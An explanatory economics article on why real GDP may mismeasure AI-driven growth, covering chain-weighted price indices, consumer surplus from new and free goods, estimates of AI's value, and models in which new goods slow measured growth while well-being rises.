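# The new goods problem: why GDP may mismeasure AI-driven growth

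## How real GDP is calculated, and why AI growth forecasts rely on it

Real gross domestic product (real GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, adjusted for price changes. Governments, central banks and investors use its growth rate as the standard summary of how fast an economy is expanding, and so do people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The new goods problem is the difficulty of measuring real GDP when products appear that did not exist before.

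The "new goods problem" refers to two difficulties that people often confuse. The first is that price statistics can miss the value consumers gain from a new, better or free product, which makes measured growth too low. Better measurement could in principle fix this. The second is that a new product can shift spending towards goods whose output grows slowly, so measured growth falls even as people become better off. The growth figure is then correct by its own definition, so measuring more accurately would not help. Telling the two apart requires knowing how statisticians calculate real GDP.

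### From money GDP to real GDP

Nominal GDP, also called current-dollar GDP, is total spending on final goods and services at current prices. It rises when the economy produces more or when prices go up. To separate the two, statisticians divide spending by a price index (or deflator), which tracks price changes from a reference year set at 100. *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook chapter from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, gives an example in which spending on a component is $14 and its price index is 112. The real quantity is then $14 ÷ 1.12 = $12.50.

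Most of BEA's source data are in dollars, not units, so it divides each component of GDP by a price index. It takes most of these indices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the consumer price index (CPI). So if a BLS index overstates inflation, real GDP growth is understated, and vice versa.

The components then have to become one total. Real growth is the sum, over all goods, of each good's spending share times the growth of its quantity:

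g = Σ σᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Suppose people spend 80% of their money on food and 20% on haircuts. If food output grows 5% and the number of haircuts grows 1%, real GDP grows 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. If people instead split their spending equally between the two, the same increases in output would give real GDP growth of 3%.

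### Three ways to weight a year's growth

Spending shares move during the year, so somebody has to decide which shares to use. BEA illustrates the choice with two fruits.

| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apples | 10 | $0.20 | 20 | $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 | $0.10 | 20 | $0.20 |

Spending rises from $5 to $9, an increase of 80%. To calculate real GDP growth, we need to separate how much of that increase comes from more fruit and how much comes from higher prices.

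A Laspeyres index values both years at first-year prices. At those prices, the first year's fruit cost $5 and the second year's would have cost $6, so real growth is 20%. Weighting each fruit's change in quantity by its share of first-year spending gives the same result. Apples made up 40% of spending and doubled, which adds 40 percentage points, while oranges made up 60% and fell by a third, which subtracts 20.

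A Paasche index values both years at second-year prices. The first year's fruit would have cost $8.50 at those prices, against the $9 that people actually spent in the second year, and growth is only 5.9%. Oranges doubled in price, so their decline now counts for more. One can also get this figure from second-year spending shares, but only with a harmonic average: divide each share by the good's growth factor, add up, and take the reciprocal. (Multiplying the second-year shares by the growth rates directly gives 41%, which is neither index.)

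A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two: √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7%. The matching Fisher price index is 1.597, and 1.127 × 1.597 = 1.800, which exactly matches the 80% rise in spending. The US has used Fisher indices for real GDP since 1996. The three growth estimates differ widely in this example because relative prices changed so much. They differ much less between two ordinary years.

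BEA computes a Fisher growth rate for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together. This is called chaining, and the whole procedure, with weights that stay up to date, is called chain weighting. If growth is 12.7% one year and 2% the next, an index that starts at 100 rises to 112.7 and then to about 115. BEA's index for the US, *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, is set to 100 in 2017 and stood at 122.5 in the third quarter of 2025.

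Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. Buyers tend to switch to products that are getting cheaper, so old prices give too much weight to the fastest-growing products. As a result, fixed weights overstated growth after the base year and understated it before. BEA also had to move the base year about every five years, which changed past growth rates each time. Chaining removed both problems, but the chained-dollar components do not add up to the total. BEA warns that chained-dollar levels exaggerate the importance of computers and similar equipment, whose output has soared as prices fell, so shares of GDP should be calculated from current-dollar spending.

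### When a good first appears

All of these formulas compare a good's price and quantity in two consecutive periods, but a new good has no price in the first.

Suppose demand for a new device falls to zero at $100, its reservation price. The device launches at $40 and 10 people each buy one. If the demand curve is a straight line, the keenest buyer would have paid almost $100 and the tenth about $40, so buyers gain $30 each on average. Their total gain is the area of a triangle, ½ × ($100 − $40) × 10, or $300. This is consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they do pay.

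Suppose the device enters an economy with $10,000 of spending. Buyers take the $400 out of their other purchases, and no other price changes. Total spending is still $10,000 and the price index has not moved, so real GDP growth is zero and does not include the $300.

The standard remedy, which the economist John Hicks proposed in 1940, is to treat the good as if it had been on sale the year before at its reservation price. In the example, the device's price then falls from $100 to $40. At first-year prices, the second year's purchases are worth $9,600 + $1,000 = $10,600, so the Laspeyres index is 1.06. The Paasche index is 1.00, and the Fisher index is about 1.03. Growth of about 3% on $10,000 recovers nearly all of the missing $300. Real GDP calculations can therefore account for a new good once somebody supplies its reservation price.

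Nobody observes that price, so economists have to estimate a demand curve to find it. Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, proposed a shortcut that needs only current spending on the good and its price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which the quantity sold falls when the price rises 1%). Consumer surplus is then half of spending divided by the elasticity, which in the example is ½ × $400 ÷ ⅔ = $300. He considers this a cautious estimate because real demand curves usually bend so that the reservation price is higher than a straight-line demand curve implies.

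US price statistics make no such adjustment. *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025), by two BLS economists, describes how new products enter the CPI. Price collectors follow a fixed sample of items, and for most items the BLS replaces the whole sample over four years. A new variety of an existing product, such as an electric bicycle, enters through this rotation. A product that fits no existing category, such as the smartwatch, is harder to add. Either way, the product enters late, so the CPI misses any price change between launch and entry, as well as the original surplus. Matsumoto and Stockburger think that missing the gains from new varieties probably biases measured inflation upwards. The CPI excludes goods that are always free, including many digital ones. Researchers have tried to value some of these by asking people how much money they would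 accept to give them up.

Experts disagree about whether an official index should count the launch gain at all. *At What Price?* (2002), a report by a US National Academies panel, considered the question and, according to Hausman, recommended that the BLS keep its existing approach. Hausman thinks that approach is badly inadequate.

### When real growth equals growth in well-being

Even with perfect measurement, it would be unclear why a sum of growth rates, weighted by spending, should reflect how well off people are. Economists have proved that it does, but their proof relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same preferences and that those preferences are homothetic. People with homothetic preferences divide their budget among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. If a household with $20,000 spends a quarter of it on food, so does one with $2 million.

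In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) sets out the argument in terms of consumption, which equals GDP if we ignore saving, government and trade. Preferences are homothetic if they can be represented by a utility function U with U(kx) = kU(x), where x is a list of quantities and k is any multiple, so doubling every quantity doubles U. The rest of the argument takes three steps.

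- Shoppers who get the most out of their budget buy each good up to the point where price ratios equal ratios of marginal utility, Uᵢ (the extra utility from one more unit of good i). Good i's spending share, pᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ pⱼxⱼ, is therefore also Uᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ Uⱼxⱼ.
- Because U doubles when everything doubles, a theorem of Euler's makes the denominator, Σ Uⱼxⱼ, equal to U itself.
- Real growth is then Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ ÷ U. Since xᵢgᵢ is the extra quantity of good i, the top line is the total gain in utility, and the whole expression is the growth rate of U.

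Under this assumption, 3% growth means that people are as well off as if they had 3% more of everything. If more of one good adds 1% this year and more of another adds 2% next year, total growth is about 3%, and it would be the same if the years were swapped. Without the assumption, having plenty of the first good may change the share of spending that goes to the second. Total growth then depends on the order, which economists call path dependence.

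The assumption is false, and nobody claims it describes how people actually behave. Trammell's counterexample is that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Economists have long known about path dependence, and it may matter little over short periods with a stable range of products. But AI forecasts tend to concern longer periods and much larger changes.

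### The growth models behind AI forecasts

Those forecasts are still stated in terms of GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the third, the economy is growing 15% a year by then. The scenarios exclude the value of AI used in household production because it lies largely outside GDP.

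Surveys use the same measure. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The median respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0%.

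Real GDP is convenient for AI growth forecasts because it gives people with very different views of AI a single number to disagree about. It is also the number that growth theory supplies. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) brings that theory together in one framework. Trammell and Korinek revised the review in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

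The model describes an economy that produces output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, with technology terms A and B that make each more productive. At present capital and labour complement each other, so adding machines without adding workers soon brings little extra output. Growth therefore depends on technology that makes workers more productive. This technology has advanced at about 2% a year in rich countries.

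Now let machines do everything that workers do. In the simplest case the two become perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Labour no longer limits growth. A becomes the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so capital in effect replicates itself. If people save a constant fraction s of output and machines do not wear out, output grows each year by the fraction sA, on top of any growth in BL. If A is 0.5 and s is 20%, output grows 10% a year even without technological progress. If labour contributes 100 units at the start and machines contribute 50, total output reaches about 1,009 after twenty years. Labour still contributes 100, so its share of income falls from two thirds to about a tenth. After fifty years the share is about 0.6%, and it continues to fall towards zero. If A also rises over time, so does the growth rate.

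Wages can hold steady or rise even as labor's share of income falls. They stagnate or keep growing at their old slow rate if capital is a perfect substitute for labor, and rise quickly if it is a close but imperfect one. Scarce land or minerals would worsen the outlook for wages and also slow growth, though perhaps not by much. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that if that share were fixed at 5%, automating production would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

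If AI automates research but people are still needed to produce goods and services, the effect on growth is smaller and less certain. In the standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β) × L^λ, where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ reflects how well research can be divided among many researchers. Long-run growth then equals population growth multiplied by λ/β, which one prominent estimate puts at about a third. If capital replaces human researchers, the multiplier rises to λ/(β − λ), or about a half. With population growing 1% a year, that raises long-run growth from about 0.33% to 0.5%.

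Growth could speed up dramatically for a time along the way. With software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Growth could even become explosive if λ exceeded β, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that it does in semiconductors and AI software. But some experiments have to be run in sequence, and firms may invest less in inventions that rivals will soon overtake. If both research and production are automated, growth keeps accelerating in most versions of the model until resources run short.

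All of this theory is about one quantity. In the original version of October 2023, Trammell and Korinek say that they treat all output as a single good. In the 2025 revision, they separate machines from consumption goods in places and split production into tasks, but they do not analyze price indices. The closest they come is a remark, in a passage on wages, that each product's share of spending shrinks as the variety of products grows. With only one good, there is one growth rate and one spending share, equal to 1, so the Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices are all equal, and no new goods can appear. Reading the growth of Y as a forecast of published real GDP requires assuming that the economy behaves as if it had a single good, which common homothetic preferences would guarantee.

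How growth is measured also matters for judging AI's risks. Trammell and Korinek observe that people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who dismiss that fear both use AI's capacity for radical growth as a proxy for the damage it could do. They call this a reasonable heuristic, since a technology that can transform an economy can probably also wreck one. In later work, Trammell argues that new goods can weaken the link between measured growth and potential damage, by holding down measured growth even as machines transform production. The review with Korinek does not include this argument.

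## Estimating the value that price indices miss when goods are new, better or free

Official price indices leave out most of the gain from a product's launch, and they often miss later improvements too. Economists have estimated the missing value in several ways, and their results range from a few hundredths of a percentage point of growth a year for Facebook to several percentage points for AI.

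### Pricing light instead of lamps

A conventional price index for lighting tracks what people buy to make light, such as candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity. When a new source replaces an old one, statisticians link it into the index at its current price, so the index omits the saving from switching. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus 1996) avoids this problem by pricing light itself. Nordhaus chose light because illumination is the same service now as it was in Babylonian times, which is true of few other things people buy.

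The unit is the lumen-hour, the light a one-lumen source gives off in an hour. The price of light is the price of the fuel divided by the light it yields. According to Nordhaus's figures, as the website HumanProgress reports them, an electric filament bulb produced 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883, and a compact fluorescent bulb produced 68.3 in 1992. A household therefore needed 385 watt-hours of electricity for 1,000 lumen-hours in 1883 and fewer than 15 in 1992. If electricity had cost the same in both years, light would have become 96% cheaper, but an index of electricity prices would have shown no change.

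Nordhaus found that conventional indices had overstated growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800, or nearly 4% a year over almost two centuries. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a separate history of lighting in the United Kingdom, found that light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had cost in 1800. One can also avoid price indices by counting how long people had to work to obtain light. Nordhaus's estimates of this, which appear in Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019), go back to 100,000 BCE.

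In official data, real wages rose 13- to 18-fold between 1800 and 1992. *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox* (Gordon 2021) recounts Nordhaus's calculation that the true rise would be about 40-fold if official indices had overstated inflation by 0.5% a year, and 190-fold if the overstatement was 1.4% a year. Neither estimate assumes that everything else improved as fast as light.

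Both rates are well below the error for light, but they are guesses about the rest of the economy. The method cannot measure the error for most other products, because few have an equivalent of the lumen. Even for light, the lumen is an incomplete measure, since it doesn't capture that electric bulbs are less smoky than oil lamps and less likely to start a fire.

### Estimating what features are worth

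Hedonic adjustment estimates a price for each product feature that buyers care about. Economists collect the prices and features of many models of a product on sale in two or more years, then run a regression of price on features, with an extra term for the year. The coefficient on the year is the price change that the features do not explain, and the index uses this figure.

Gordon did this for women's dresses in the catalogues of Sears, the American mail-order retailer. On average, a dress that weighed 10% more cost about 7% more if its other features were the same. So if this year's dress costs 20% more than last year's and is 10% heavier, the adjustment counts about 7% as better quality and records inflation of 12%.

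Bäcker-Peral and Wittenbrink (2026), in *Cataloging Growth*, applied the technique to a far larger set of goods, using 5.1 million Sears listings from 1900 to 1990. They used large language models to extract product information and converted the text into embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent its meaning). They then estimated how price varied with those numbers, instead of choosing a short list of features by hand. Real consumption of goods grew 39-fold over the 90 years with their index, compared with 10.3-fold with standard deflators, or 4.2% a year instead of 2.6%. The gap is widest before the Second World War.

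Corrections this large imply implausibly low incomes when extended far enough into the past. Charles Hulten, who discussed Nordhaus's work at a conference, made this point first, and Gordon illustrated it with his own calculations. If official indices had overstated inflation by 1.4% a year since 1800, the median American household in 1800 would have lived on $143 a year in 1992 prices, enough to buy 1.3 pounds of potatoes a day with nothing left for clothes or shelter. Extending the same bias back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died, would leave a household with 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day, yet Gordon observes that the people in Bruegel's paintings look rather well fed.

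He concluded that official indices must at some point have understated inflation for some necessities, and dresses are an example. Between 1914 and 1988 his hedonic index for dresses rose 3.65% a year, while the CPI for dresses rose 2.37%. Over the whole period, his index rose about 15-fold and the CPI less than sixfold.

The reason seems to be when sellers change their prices. The CPI traditionally tracked the price of the same item or a very similar one. Computer makers tend to cut prices when they bring out a new model, but clothing sellers tend to raise them when styles change, and an index that compares only identical items misses the increase. In 1979, Gordon's hedonic index rose 27%, while an index of identical dresses from the same catalogues rose 4.5%. The second index effectively depended on one dress, whose price rose from $11.44 to $11.99.

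The two Sears studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Gordon's hedonic index for dresses rose more slowly than the CPI until 1947, as one would expect from Bäcker-Peral and Wittenbrink's results, and rose faster only after that. Dresses also improved very little over the century, unlike refrigerators and radios.

A bigger worry is that both studies depend on one retailer, Sears. Gordon found that between 1914 and 1947 the prices of identical clothes rose about 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly at Sears than in the CPI. He suggests that Sears was then an aggressive discounter, as Walmart is now, so some of the pre-war gap may come from Sears undercutting its rivals rather than from quality that official statistics missed. The potato calculation rules out applying the same correction to everything for several centuries, but it doesn't refute an estimate that starts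 in 1900.

Hedonic adjustment is also hard to apply to the products that matter most here, which change quickly or are free. It can value a feature only if someone has recorded it and it appears on products with different prices. Smartphones gained new features so often that the BLS considered the technique unworkable for them and didn't start using it until January 2018. Free apps have no prices to put in the regression.

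### Asking what people would accept to give a good up

A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which they would give up a good for a stated time. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used such valuations to build an alternative to GDP. The B stands for "benefits".

Their 2023 manuscript gives the example of a person who used to buy a phone and a camera and now buys a smartphone for the price of the phone alone. The person still has both functions and saves the price of the camera. Without a quality adjustment, GDP falls by exactly the amount the person gains.

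To value Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,885 American users in 2016 and 2017 and offered each one a randomly chosen sum, from $1 to $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers carried out the choice for one in 200 of them, and checked online that those who took the money stayed away. The researchers estimated from the share who refused at each price that the median user would want $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, to give up Facebook.

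They used this to recalculate growth in two ways. The simpler one adds the value of Facebook to nominal GDP, as if it were income. That value was $102 billion in 2017, with 202 million users, and zero in 2003, before Facebook existed. Including it raises real GDP growth over the period from 28.82% to 29.50%, or by 0.05 percentage points a year.

The other method uses Hicks's reservation price, and its result depends heavily on how that price is estimated. The researchers' preferred estimate, $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, adds 0.11 points a year to growth. Hausman's straight-line rule gives a price of $780, which adds only 0.01 points. Including the most extreme offers raises the price to $8,126, which adds 0.37 points. The experiment provides little information about the top of the demand curve, where the reservation price lies.

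For smartphone cameras, the team asked 213 students at a Dutch university how much they would need to be paid to go without one for a month. The team used tamper-proof tape to seal the cameras of some of those who accepted. The estimated median was €68 a month, with a 95% confidence interval of €34 to €137. By comparison, a camera adds perhaps €70 to the one-time price of a phone. The manuscript's abstract reports an effect on growth of 0.63 percentage points a year, but the calculation in its text gives 0.21. That calculation applies the students' valuations to 12 million people.

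More recent surveys cover generative AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to do so. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* (2026) updates the figure to $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users; the value per user fell slightly.

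These totals rest on a minority who value AI very highly. The median user in March 2026 would have accepted about $11 a month. For Facebook the researchers used the median so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Doing the same for AI would cut $172 billion to about $16 billion. The mean is the right number for a total, but here it depends on the 12% of people who turned down even $500, and nobody knows what they would have accepted. (The researchers capped everyone at $500, so the true mean could be higher.)

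The medians are also unstable. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025), a set of slides from May 2025, gave a very preliminary median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, based on surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. The 2026 paper reports a median for all AI tools together of $0.52 in a small survey from December 2024 and about $3 in July 2025. People should value all AI tools together at least as much as ChatGPT alone. Part of the problem may be that the AI surveys were hypothetical, so nobody lost access. In the Facebook experiments, people asked for more money when the choice was real, so it is hard to say whether the AI surveys overstate or understate the value.

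Even so, the surplus probably exceeds what people pay. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated it at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue at four leading AI companies. But a large surplus doesn't necessarily mean fast growth. A $67 billion rise in the value of AI to consumers between July 2025 and July 2026 would equal about 0.2% of US GDP.

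Some statisticians object that surplus does not belong in GDP because it is not production. Paul Schreyer of the OECD develops this point in *Accounting for Free Digital Services and Household Production* (2019). Facebook earned about $25 per user from advertising in 2017, a small fraction of the $500 that Americans said they would need to give it up. It is odd that a profit-seeking company charges users nothing if they would pay hundreds of dollars.

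Schreyer argues that households produce most of the value themselves. They combine Facebook with their own devices and time to make leisure, much as they combine ingredients and time to make dinner. National accounts exclude both kinds of household production. He calculated that from 2004 to 2017, a broader measure that included leisure from Facebook would have grown between 0.04 percentage points a year more slowly and 0.2 points faster than US GDP, depending on how much each user benefits from others joining.

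Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that GDP measures production and say that this is why another measure is needed. That seems right, though a valuation of Facebook can show that GDP is a poor guide to well-being, not that it has measured production badly.

### Deflating AI by its capability

The most direct way to measure AI's output is to track the cost of a given level of ability. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates US spending on AI computing from data centres' electricity use. It converts the electricity into hours of use for each type of chip and prices those hours at chip rental rates. Estimated spending rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025.

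The price index is harder to build. For the use of finished models, they took data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Each month, they tracked the price per token (a fragment of a word) of the cheapest model in each band of benchmark scores. This price fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But models used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price of an answer fell more slowly, by 94%, or 16-fold.

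For training new models, they used an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by two thirds each year. They assumed that computing power is split evenly between training and use, because firms publish little about the split. From these inputs, they calculated that quality-adjusted AI output grew 2,271% in 2025, to nearly 24 times its level the year before.

A rough calculation shows how much such a number could affect GDP. It assumes that all AI output went to final buyers and that the quantity of everything else stayed fixed. Nominal US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025, so AI's share of spending rose from about 0.3% to 0.7%. The three index formulas give very different results.

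| Index | Prices used | AI output in 2024 | AI output in 2025 | Percentage points added to growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laspeyres | 2024 | $90 billion | $2,145 billion | 7 |
| Paasche | 2025 | $9 billion | $219 billion | 0.7 |
| Fisher | Both | – | – | 3.8 |

The Laspeyres figure values AI output in 2025 at over $2 trillion, which nobody would have paid. The Paasche figure values the previous year's output at the later, much lower price. The Fisher index, which the US uses, averages the two, but that average is fragile when prices change this much. If statisticians linked the index every month instead of every year, and AI output and its share rose steadily, AI would add only about 1.5 points to growth. So even if the 2,271% is accepted in full, a wide range of growth rates is possible.

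The 2,271% may be too high or too low. Korinek and McKelvey's main caveat is that benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. People use powerful models for simple tasks, and a model that gets twice as many answers right isn't necessarily worth twice as much to them. The figure may be too low because a new top band of performance enters the index only in the month after it appears, to avoid distorting the comparison. The index therefore still has the new goods problem, since it leaves out what buyers gain when a model first does something no model could do before.

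### Why official GDP shows much less

Businesses use most AI output to make other goods and services, and GDP counts only the final product to avoid counting the same work twice.

Suppose a law firm spends $10 on AI to draft a contract that it sells for $1,000. GDP includes the $1,000. Now the AI becomes 20 times better for the same $10, but the contract is no different. With a perfect price index, the AI company's measured output and the law firm's measured input would both rise 20-fold. The two cancel, so real GDP would not change. It would rise if the firm used the better AI to write more contracts, but if the firm wrote better ones instead, real GDP would rise only if the price index for legal services reflected the improvement.

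This is why Korinek and McKelvey treat a boost of 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 as an upper bound. It would require every quality gain in AI to pass straight through to final products. They do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change headline growth materially. They also note that earlier research on the internet and computing found real errors in official statistics, but these were too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

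Some AI output counts as final, including household subscriptions, exports and model training, which resembles other investment in research. Statistical agencies are cautious about adjusting the prices of this output for quality. Even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors, a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year is exceptional, whereas Korinek and McKelvey's index for AI falls 94%.

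The free versions of AI services are missing from household consumption. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service, out of some 400 million weekly users.

The latest international standard for national accounts, the 2025 System of National Accounts, lists AI as a separate type of software. But Coyle and Poquiz note that statistical agencies do not yet collect data on which AI services firms buy, and surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not how much. AI built into existing software, such as an office suite, is even harder to track. It should be counted as an improvement in the quality of that software, but this would depend on the same price indices that measure quality poorly elsewhere.

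Korinek and McKelvey expect the gap between AI output and GDP to matter more if AI starts to replace workers. Better chips and free websites still needed people to use them, which limited how much they could add to the economy. If AI can do the work by itself, its price may depend on the wages of the people it replaces rather than the price of last year's model. The price would then fall more slowly, and more of the growth in AI output would show up in GDP.

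## How new goods can slow measured growth while people become better off

An invention that made everyone better off could still reduce real GDP growth, even if statisticians knew the exact value of every product launch, quality improvement and free app. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different products' output, weighted by spending, so a popular new product whose output grows slowly lowers the average. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) separates this effect from the missing consumer surplus that economists usually worry about.

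### Full automation followed by 1.5% growth

Trammell's example has two goods and a fixed population. Everyone has the utility function

U = ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of each good. An extra unit of good 1 adds 1/x₁ to utility, so it is worth less the more of it people have. An extra unit of good 2 always adds 1.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2% a year, so GDP does too. In year 0, when each person has one unit of good 1, a new technology fully automates production of good 1 and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make, and at that moment an extra unit of either would add the same utility. Good 2 therefore launches exactly at its reservation price, the lowest price at which demand for it is zero, so price indices miss no consumer surplus.

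For the next 14 years, productivity in making both goods grows 30% a year. A second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so all the extra output is good 2, and GDP grows 30% a year. With continuous compounding, output reaches about 67 units (e^4.2), of which 66 are good 2.

After that, productivity in making good 1 grows 100% a year, while productivity in making good 2 stops growing. Whenever the quantity of good 1 doubles, its marginal utility halves, and so does its price. Its share of spending therefore stays at 1/67, and GDP growth is

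(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5%

This is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown 30% a year for those 14 years and 100% a year after that, but people would have been much worse off. In year 14, utility is about 66 with good 2 and only 4.2 without it. Utility then rises by 1 a year in both cases, so the economy without good 2 stays more than 60 years behind, even though its GDP grows 67 times as fast.

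The result depends partly on the logarithm, which keeps good 1's share of spending constant. If the growth of good 1 accelerated, GDP growth would accelerate too, from a much lower level. But if the utility people could get from good 1 were limited, its share would shrink towards zero, and so would GDP growth.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell suspects that people's utility from the goods available today has a limit. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) give the example of Nathan Rothschild, a banker with an enormous fortune who died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods on sale at the time would not have saved him, but antibiotics might have.

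Their example begins with an economy that produces only food, where output grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year. Total utility is the sum of the utility from each good, and the utility from each good has a ceiling. A simple function with this property is u(c) = c/(1 + c), which rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity c increases. The table applies this function to an economy that starts with 10 units of food and 1 of string quartets.

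| Year | Food | Quartets | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth | Utility with quartets | Utility with food only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 25% | 2.0% | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 115 | 1.6 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1,315 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Food becomes so plentiful that its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Quartets stay scarce, so they take up nearly all spending, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. This is the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards goods whose productivity grows slowly, pulling down overall growth. Without quartets, real GDP would rise 131-fold over the century instead of about 3.5-fold, but no amount of food alone can raise utility above 1.

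In this example, measuring the launch perfectly would add a one-time jump in real GDP of about tenfold, as the supply of quartets went from zero to one unit. The food-only economy would still overtake the economy with quartets after about 65 years.

Trammell uses the same two goods to illustrate path dependence. Suppose that after a century people lose their quartets. They are left with only food, 131 times as much as at the start, just as if nobody had ever invented quartets. Real GDP ends at 131 times its starting level if quartets never existed, but at about 1% of its starting level if they came and went, even with perfect measurement throughout. When quartets arrive, food is still fairly scarce and takes up a good part of spending. By the time they disappear, food is so cheap that quartets dominate spending until hardly any are left, so losing them subtracts far more from GDP than gaining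 them added.

### Why a ceiling on utility breaks the link with GDP

Real GDP growth matches the growth of well-being if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that their ranking of two baskets of goods stays the same when both grow by the same multiple. Trammell and Jones show that if the utility from each good has a ceiling, scaling up both baskets can reverse the ranking.

With the function above, a basket containing 0.1 units each of food and quartets gives utility of 0.18, while a basket containing one unit of food and no quartets gives 0.5, so people prefer the food. If both baskets are 1,000 times larger, the mixed basket gives 1.98 and the food basket gives just under 1, so people prefer the mixture. Their preference shifts from food alone to variety as they consume more because they can get nearly all the utility a good offers and can do without either good altogether.

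It also limits how much a better price index can help. In an earlier talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Nordhaus had suggested valuing a new kind of product by the income a person would need to be just as well off without it. But if even an unlimited supply of horses is worse than a modern middle-class life, no such income exists. Trammell argues that economists often respond by saying that inflation must have been lower than the statistics showed, which mistakenly assumes there is a right way to convert modern consumption into horses.

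He thinks this applies only to products that do something new. A loaf of bread twice the usual size offers nothing that two ordinary loaves don't, so a standard price adjustment can account for it.

### Steady GDP growth while every good becomes free

Both examples so far include a good whose output grows slowly or not at all. Trammell has also built a model in which people's ability to make every good eventually grows explosively, yet GDP keeps growing at the same rate.

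The model has an endless sequence of goods, each of which becomes free on its own date. As that date approaches, productivity in making the good rises faster and faster until supply is unlimited. Trammell compares this with books. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are free and unlimited, so spending has moved to new books, which are still scarce.

People have an unlimited supply of the goods that have already become free. They spend their money on goods that will become free within the next year, since anything further off is still too expensive. Spending on each good rises from zero, peaks about four months before the good becomes free, and then falls back to zero as people get nearly as much as they want. Its output grows at a rate of 289% a year six months before it becomes free, 483% one month before, and over 6,000% one day before.

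Those growth rates barely affect GDP because a good's share of spending is smallest when its output is growing fastest. If i is the number of years until a good becomes free, its share of spending is proportional to −4i ln(i) and its growth rate is −1/(i ln(i)). Their product is 4 at every value of i, and adding up over the year's worth of goods gives constant GDP growth of 400% a year. The exact figure comes from the numbers Trammell chose, but the important result is that growth stays constant while more and more goods become unlimited. Well-being rises steadily too, since each year brings another set of goods that people can have for free.

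Real products seem to follow a similar pattern. Trammell cites the economist James Bessen's finding that several important categories of goods made up a growing share of GDP as they first became abundant and a shrinking share later. Trammell tentatively suggests that a model like this one helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

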